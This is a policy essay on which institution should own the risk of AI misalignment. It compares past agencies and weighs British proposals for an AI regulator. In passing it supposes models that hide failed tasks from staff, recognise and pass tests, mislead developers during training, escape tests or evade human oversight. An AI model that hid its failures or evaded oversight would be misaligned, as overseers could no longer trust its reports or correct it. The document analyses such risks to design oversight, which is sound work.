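Having fewer regulators did not solve the problem either. Britain put financial supervision under a single authority in 2001 and, according to *The Shape of Financial Regulation*, abolished that authority in 2013. Kohn also blames complacency after years of calm, which a clearer mandate might not have prevented.

#### A council and a committee

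The Treasury Secretary chairs the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose other nine voting members are the heads of eight regulatory agencies and an insurance expert. The council can place an important non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations, and an agency that receives one must follow it or explain why it won't.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can make similar recommendations, but it can also order supervisors to make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad times. When Kohn spoke, the committee's ten members included the heads of the two main supervisors and four outsiders, including him.

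Money market funds were an early test for the American council. Many savers treat these funds like bank accounts, and they rushed to withdraw their money after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The council decided that the 2010 reforms were not enough. Some current and former members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, objected that the council was interfering with the commission's independence. The commission tightened its rules in 2014, but investors rushed out of some of the funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds.

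Kohn thought the council had improved cooperation but had too few tools and, with the Treasury Secretary as chair, was too close to electoral politics. Money and Banking's *Who does macropru for nonbanks* also criticized the council's lack of tools. Kohn was comparing the council with his own committee, so he was not a neutral judge. He admitted that the British arrangement puts a lot of authority in one institution, which makes it harder to hold that institution to account or get a second opinion.

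Later events support part of his case. The council placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but MetLife persuaded a court to overturn the decision about it, and by late 2018 none of the four remained under that supervision. By contrast, the British committee was able to remove an extra capital requirement when the pandemic arrived in March 2020, which freed banks to lend more.

But the committee's orders don't cover the whole financial system. In 2018 it pointed out the need to monitor pension funds that invested with borrowed money. Four years later, falling government bond prices forced many of these funds to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. The committee had seen the risk, but other regulators were responsible for the funds.

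Financial regulators could study centuries of banking crises, and governments already had legal powers over banks. A body responsible for misaligned AI would have neither advantage. Britain mostly had to let a new committee direct existing tools such as capital requirements. No one knows of anything comparable that AI developers could hold in reserve to make a misaligned model less dangerous.

### A department made of 22 agencies

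After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Unlike NASA's asteroid office, which is short of staff, the department opened in 2003 with about 170,000 employees.

The political scientists Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne nevertheless concluded in 2011 that the result was an "anemic" policy regime. May and Jochim's *Policy Regime Perspectives* (2012) uses "regime" to mean the ideas, institutions and political support that together govern a problem. A strong regime gets agencies with different jobs to work towards the same purpose. A new department can provide an institution without providing the ideas or political support.

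People disagreed about what homeland security was, and *Changing Homeland Security* finds at least seven defensible definitions, from preventing terrorism to dealing with every kind of hazard. The Coast Guard still had to rescue sailors and FEMA still had to prepare for hurricanes, so a definition that suited one agency could make another's main work look secondary. Critics partly blamed FEMA's loss of independence for its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

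The FBI and the CIA, two of the organisations the department most needed, also stayed outside its authority. Congress kept most of its old committee structure, and in 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some oversight of the department. *The Disaster after 9/11*, an especially harsh assessment, argues that the merger displaced the agencies' missions and left the department understaffed and underfunded despite its size.

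May and his colleagues were judging how well the government organised itself, which is easier to observe than the department's effect on terrorism. Their findings don't prove that the department failed to prevent it. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of September 11, and nobody can say how much credit the department deserves for that.

Homeland security is a poor model for misalignment in one important respect. Police forces, border guards and spies had been dealing with terrorists for decades, so Congress had large organisations to combine. Only a few small public bodies specialise in how AI systems acquire unintended goals. Merging them would be much easier, but the merged body would still have few staff.

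### What differed between the cases

| | NASA's asteroid office | US financial council | Bank of England committee | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A comet hitting Jupiter, then Chelyabinsk and an audit | The 2008 crisis | The 2008 crisis | The September 11 attacks |
| Measurable target | 90% of objects of a given size | None for stability as a whole | None for stability as a whole | None for security as a whole |
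| Relevant skills | Strong in the host agency | Spread among members | Strong in the host institution | Spread among 22 agencies |
| Budget | Small, and competes with other science | Small | Draws on the central bank's staff | Large, but divided among many tasks |
| Authority over other bodies | Non-binding agreements | Mostly recommendations | Orders to supervisors on defined matters | Controls its own agencies, but not the FBI or CIA |

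All four bodies were created after a visible event, though not always a disaster at home. A bigger shock led to faster action, but not obviously to a better owner. Congress passed the law creating the homeland security department 14 months after the attacks. NASA set up its office more than 21 years after the comet, when the office's purpose was already widely understood.

Authority over other bodies seems to matter most when the risk comes from outside the responsible body. NASA could count asteroids without anyone's permission, but the American financial council needed the Securities and Exchange Commission to change its rules. A body responsible for misalignment risk would be in the council's position. Money matters too, although the homeland security department had far more of it than NASA's office and a much less clearly defined job.

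These patterns come from only four bodies, and the list includes only risks that ended up with an owner. Other risks may have had a trigger and a willing agency and still never been assigned an owner.

The asteroid case also complicates the claim that governments neglect a risk because it has no owner. Before the office existed, NASA had already met its first target and its search budget had grown about tenfold. JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016) presents the office as a formal version of a programme already running. The duty that Congress gave NASA in 1998 probably mattered more than the office, and Congress had to care about asteroids before it would create that duty.

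A legislature could give an AI agency a target as easy to count as NASA's asteroid target, such as having outside experts test 90% of frontier models before developers use them internally. The agency could use the embarrassment of a missed target to ask for more money or power. But a passed test would offer less assurance than a well-tracked asteroid's path, which astronomers can usually predict for decades, because the model may have recognised the test and its developer may replace it within months.

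## One accountable owner or many sector regulators

Britain has so far regulated AI mostly through bodies it already had. Since a white paper in 2023, the government has asked existing regulators to apply general principles to AI in the industries they supervise. The government also has AISI, which tests frontier models when developers agree, and it names a lead department for each national risk. In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees concluded that Britain also needs a new regulator, but they proposed quite different jobs for it.

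### How Britain shares the work

The white paper's five principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. Parliament has not written them into law. At least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, supervises banks that use AI, and the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals that do.

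According to 2024 guidance for these regulators, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, people must be able to intervene in an AI system's operations and interrupt them, however safe or autonomous the system is. A regulator can apply this to a hospital fairly easily by asking who would switch the system off and how.

It is harder to apply to the company that made the model. Suppose a developer sells one model to a bank, a hospital and an electricity network, and in all three places the model hides failed tasks from the staff. The FCA could make the bank stop using it, the Care Quality Commission could act against the hospital, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, could act against the network. Each would probably see a local lapse in supervision. None of them would normally have the authority to demand the developer's training records, and none could make the developer train the model differently.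 (Finance has a partial exception. If the Treasury designates a supplier as critical to the industry, the financial regulators can supervise the services it sells to banks.)

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) makes the same complaint more generally. The British laws that could cover AI apply mainly when someone uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block the release if the risks are unacceptable.

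AISI examines models before release. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. Another funds research into aligning AI systems with what people intend. But AISI has no statutory power, so developers can decline to answer its questions.

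Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on legislation. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, told MPs that she was thinking more about specific areas for action than about a single large bill.

### Who leads on loss of control

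Under the lead-department system, the environment department leads on flooding in England and the health department on pandemics. The government does not seem to have publicly named a lead department for loss of control over AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology came closest to being the lead body. In autumn 2023 it set up a Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to coordinate efforts to make AI risks less likely and less damaging. The House of Lords Library includes loss of control among those risks. A named team therefore has a duty to coordinate this work, though that is a weaker duty than being accountable for the result.

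A larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replaced that department in the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister took office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works for both the new department and the Cabinet Office and attends Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The new department presumably inherited the lead, but it also has to promote business and trade, so it has much the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department. Narayan's joint post could help in an emergency, because the Cabinet Office already coordinates the response to the worst emergencies, but it also makes it less clear which department would have to explain a failure.

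Officials have taken the danger seriously in public. Narayan said in December 2025 that it "warrants close attention". In October, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He said it would be reasonable to expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about this and added, "We're on the case", but none of the three regulates AI developers.

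The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since told a committee of senior MPs that AI could outpace human oversight, and announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He also proposed four safeguards, including keeping people able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene, and requiring developers to report incidents. He wants countries to agree on the four safeguards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

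Burnham's committee could settle arguments between departments, because its decisions bind ministers, but like Clayton's task force in Washington, it has no statutory powers over developers. Cabinet committees also meet in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this one has acted on a particular risk. Other issues will also take up its time. At the same hearing, Burnham had to discuss a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government was treating as AI-enabled. If people used AI tools to carry it out, it was misuse, which police and cybersecurity officials already know how to start dealing with.

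### Two committees, two regulators

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, published its report on September 14, 2026. It found that many regulators handle some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. The committee wants an AI bill and one independent oversight body established in law. People could take their concerns to this body, which would also monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish companies. Some high-risk systems would need approval before use.

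The government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments". That could mean the government replied without promising anything or did not reply at all, and it does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Burnham's Cabinet committee and his four safeguards come closest to an answer, but they include neither the bill nor the regulator.

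The report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and is less about misalignment than the demand for a single regulator might suggest. Its examples include software that flags workers for discipline without good reason and cameras that recognise faces in public places. The report also covers loss of control. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore instructions, and Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of artificial superintelligence among the proposed prohibitions.

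A regulator built to this design could easily be responsible for AI without paying much attention to misalignment. Thousands of people might complain to it about automated decisions, and it could count the complaints it resolved, but nobody would complain about a model that misled its developer during training. Biber's work on agencies with several goals suggests that the regulator would assign its staff to the complaints rather than to misalignment.

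The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, proposed something closer to an accountable owner for the risk of misalignment. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, describes ten gaps in British safeguards, including no power to stop a dangerous system, no legal right of access to models, and weak controls on training and on developers' internal use of models.

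The committee proposes dividing the work by function, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, since they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and prohibit a release. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it would have clear authority over a model that had never been released.

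### The case for one owner

The usual argument for a single body is that it would have more expertise, be clearly accountable for failures, and have a budget large enough to be worth defending.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares how well legislatures, agencies and courts could manage the risks of AI. Legislatures are elected, so they should decide what a law is for and how much danger the public has to accept. But legislators have little technical knowledge and even less time. In 2012 the Democrats' campaign committee recommended that new members of Congress spend four to five hours a day on calls, largely to raise money. Courts are good at working out what happened in a particular case and who should pay for it, but they have to wait until somebody is hurt, and they see mostly the evidence that the two sides choose to present.

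An agency can hire specialists, investigate without waiting for a lawsuit and act before there is any harm. Scherer would therefore have the legislature set the goals, a new AI agency write the rules and the courts allocate responsibility after harm occurs. The agency would certify AI systems, which would limit their makers' liability. The maker of an uncertified system would be fully liable for harm even if it had been careful. A developer could apparently still release an uncertified system and accept that liability, which is a weak deterrent if the damage could be more than the company can pay for.

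Scherer compares agencies with courts and legislatures, so most of his argument shows only that some agency should have the job and doesn't favor one agency over thirteen. But he also quotes James Landis, a former dean of Harvard Law School, who thought expertise required people who could work on one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year". An FCA official who looks at AI between other cases won't develop that expertise.

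Suppose Britain could find 65 people who understood how models acquire unintended goals. If it split them equally among 13 regulators, each would get five, probably too few to run serious tests on a frontier model. A single body overseeing five developers would have 13 people for each. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators told the Joint Committee that money and staff are a bigger problem than powers.

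AISI already has many of these specialists, but Scherer gave a reason for having an owner as well, seven years before AISI existed. He thought public research into AI safety would not be enough on its own, because private spending would far exceed it and somebody would still have to get developers to use the results. AISI can work out how to monitor an agent and publish the method, but a developer that finds the method expensive can choose not to use it.

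It is easier to assign blame when one regulator is responsible. If the three regulators in the earlier example each missed the model's tendency to hide failures, a parliamentary committee would have to question three chief executives, who could all truthfully say that the model's training was outside their remit. A single regulator could not use that excuse. But if Caviola and colleagues are right, fear of blame could also make it slower to give a warning.

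The weakest argument for a single AI regulator is that its funding would be safer. A minister who wanted to save £10 million could take it from AI work spread across 13 budgets without anybody noticing, whereas a cut to an AI regulator would make the news. But NASA's asteroid office had a clear job and its own name, and it was still underfunded.

### The case for several

Regulators who know an industry can recognise when an AI system is behaving unusually in it. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might not know enough to understand uses as different as healthcare and legal services, and might apply the same rules to all of them. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the House of Lords in June that he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel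 Parliament, 2026). Some regulators think they can handle AI in their own field. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, told the Joint Committee that current law could cope with AI's challenges to privacy.

This argument is strong for uses of AI but much weaker for misalignment. A hospital inspector is well placed to notice missing appointments, but finding out why the model concealed the loss takes knowledge of the model, and the explanation may be the same in a hospital as in a bank. Scherer points out that some agencies cover one type of problem across many industries, such as the American commission that deals with discrimination at work. A regulator for misalignment would be this kind of agency.

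Several regulators may also be harder for an industry to win over than one. A developer seeking leniency from a single regulator has only one set of officials to befriend, hire or threaten with a lawsuit. If there are several regulators and any one of them can act against the developer alone, it has to win over all of them. In Britain today, none of the regulators can stop a model, so a developer would gain little from capturing them.

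The best argument for several bodies is that one can catch what another misses. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on an airliner whose rudder developed a fault, and the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft to compensate. Landau wondered why government reformers were so keen to remove this kind of spare capacity by treating any overlap between agencies as waste. He argued that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts can fail separately, and that American government, with its divided powers and its states, had been built that way.

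#### Three watchers and one good one

The numbers below are invented, but they show what Landau's argument depends on. Three public bodies watch the same developer. Each misses 30% of the real warning signs, and a warning does some good if at least one of them notices it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same warning is

0.3³ = 0.027,

or 2.7%. A single owner with better staff might miss 10%. Three mediocre watchers are much better than that.

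They are unlikely to be fully independent, however. All three may rely on the same information from the developer, or run similar tests that the model has learned to recognise. Suppose that about a fifth of each one's failures have a cause that affects all of them. There is then a 6% chance that a warning defeats everybody at once, and otherwise each has a 24% chance of missing it for reasons of its own. (The two causes sometimes coincide, so each watcher's total is slightly under 30%.) The chance that all three miss it becomes

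0.06 + 0.94 × 0.24³ ≈ 0.07.

The three regulators have lost most of their advantage over a single owner. Most of the remaining risk comes from causes of failure they share, and adding a fourth regulator of the same kind would do almost nothing about those causes.

Sharing the job can also make each watcher worse at it. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that people who know they have backup may shirk, for much the same reason that agencies hang back in the volunteer's dilemma. If each of the three now misses about half the warnings, with the same share of common causes, the calculation is

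0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40³ ≈ 0.16.

| Who is watching | Each body misses | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies, independent failures | 30% | 2.7% |
| Three bodies, about a fifth of failures shared | about 30% | about 7% |
| The same three, relying on each other | about half | about 16% |
| One well-staffed owner | 10% | 10% |

So three bodies that rely on each other do worse than one good owner. In this example, they start to do worse when each misses a little more than a third of the warnings, which is close to the rate they started with.

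The result also depends heavily on the single owner missing only 10%. If it were no better than the others and missed 30%, even the three slack watchers would easily do better. The case for one owner therefore depends on concentrated responsibility making people much better at the job. That might happen for misalignment, where specialists are scarce, but nobody has measured the effect.

More regulators also raise more false alarms. If three regulators each wrongly object to 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to about 14% of those models (1 − 0.95³). Developers could fairly complain if a single objection were enough to stop a release.

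That suggests having more than one body do the monitoring, especially if they use different methods and sources of information. The power to stop a training run is harder to share, because each body may wait for another to act, or, if they must all agree, they may never do so.

### Who can compel whom

A government can combine a responsible body with many regulators in several ways, which look similar on an organisation chart but differ greatly in who has to obey whom.

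| Design | Who can compel whom | The model that hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | The prime minister can direct ministers. The department usually can't direct independent regulators in individual cases, or developers without a statute | The department brings the FCA, the Care Quality Commission and Ofgem together and asks the developer for help |
| Coordinating council | Depends on its law, from nobody at all to orders that its members must follow | The council sees that the three cases are connected and recommends what each member should do |
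| Central model regulator, with sector regulators for uses | The central body can compel developers, and sector regulators can compel the companies that use the model | The central body demands the training records and can order the developer to fix or withdraw the model |

A lead department is the easiest of these options to set up, and Britain could do it immediately. The prime minister would only have to announce that the business secretary is responsible for loss of control, and Parliament could then question a particular person about it. The department could write an emergency plan, run exercises and ask for money, but in a crisis it would be relying on the developer's goodwill.

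Britain already has a weak form of council, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Four regulators, including the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, use it to share information, but it can't give them orders. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a stronger body. His bill would create an AI Authority to monitor and evaluate how well the whole regulatory framework works (Holmes, 2025, *AI Regulation Report 2*). Regulators tend to like this approach, under which they would keep their independence. Computer Weekly reports that they told the Joint Committee they preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator.

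A council would be quite good at noticing that a bank, a hospital and an electricity network had the same problem. Parliament could let it give orders, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can, but that wouldn't help with the AI developer if none of the council's members had any power over it.

The third design fixes that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's regulator and the proposed AI office in the US Commerce Department would both fit it. Australia is moving toward the same design. Its government announced on November 10 that it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers and proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with employee-level access.

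The difficulty is deciding whether a failure comes from the model or from how it was used. The hospital may have given its agent badly written instructions that rewarded it for reporting success. The central regulator would blame the hospital, and the Care Quality Commission might blame the model. One body needs a duty to investigate first, and the central regulator is the better choice because it can get evidence from the developer and find out whether the bank has had the same problem. Withdrawing the model could also harm patients if the hospital had come to depend on it. The Care Quality Commission should therefore have a say in how quickly the model is withdrawn, but a veto would let any one of 13 regulators keep a dangerous model running.

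Separating AISI from the regulator divides responsibility further. Developers may be more open with scientists who can't fine them, and AISI could check whether the regulator's decisions made sense. But AISI could also report something alarming and hear nothing more. Requiring the regulator to answer AISI's warnings in writing within a few days would help. Under a related idea from Australia's committee for keeping companies open, regulators could not base penalties on information that companies had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently.

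The central model regulator looks like the best of the three designs for dealing with misalignment, mainly because it is the only one in which someone can change what happens during training. A council might do just as well as a central regulator at dealing with discrimination by a recruitment tool.

### Captured, slow or premature

A new agency could end up working for the industry it was meant to restrain. Scherer notes that when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in the private sector. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the companies it regulates and would lose people to them. Its staff might be reluctant to offend a future employer.

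That is a real danger, but the present arrangement does not avoid it. AISI can see developers' models only if they cooperate, which gives the companies influence over it even if nobody is captured. A right of access would reduce that influence, as would making officials wait a long time before taking jobs with developers and publishing the reasons for each decision to let a model go ahead. Scherer also thinks money buys influence in legislatures and courts as well as in agencies, and he declines to say which it affects most.

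The complaint about slowness is better supported. Britain published its plan to regulate harmful content online in April 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the regulator could start enforcing the first main duties in March 2025, almost six years after the plan. An AI regulator on that timetable, starting from the Commons committee's report in November 2026, would begin work in the autumn of 2032, when frontier models will probably have changed greatly.

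But the regulator in that case was Ofcom, which had existed since 2003, so using an existing body did not make the process quick. Deciding what the law should say took most of the time. A short law could give AISI a right of access to models and give a minister an emergency power to halt training, leaving the detailed rules for later. Ministers would at first use the power with little guidance, and some developers would go to court over it.

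The hardest objection is that it is too soon to set up a regulator. Nobody has a reliable test for misalignment, so a regulator set up now might require companies to pass tests that measure the wrong thing. Scherer worried about this in 2016, arguing that lawmakers have flexibility when designing an agency but lose much of it once the law has passed, and that experts on today's AI may struggle to judge later systems.

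He was writing when AI research was scattered and he could not be sure who would build the most capable systems. He guessed correctly that large, visible companies would, which makes regulating the developers easier than he had feared. There is still no good test, which is a reason to keep particular tests out of the statute and let the regulator change its requirements every year if necessary, but a much weaker reason to deny the regulator the power to demand an agent's logs or to stop a test from which agents keep escaping.

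Waiting for the science also leaves sector regulators in their current position. If 65 specialists in one body don't yet know how to recognise a misaligned model, teams of five at each of 13 regulators will not do any better.
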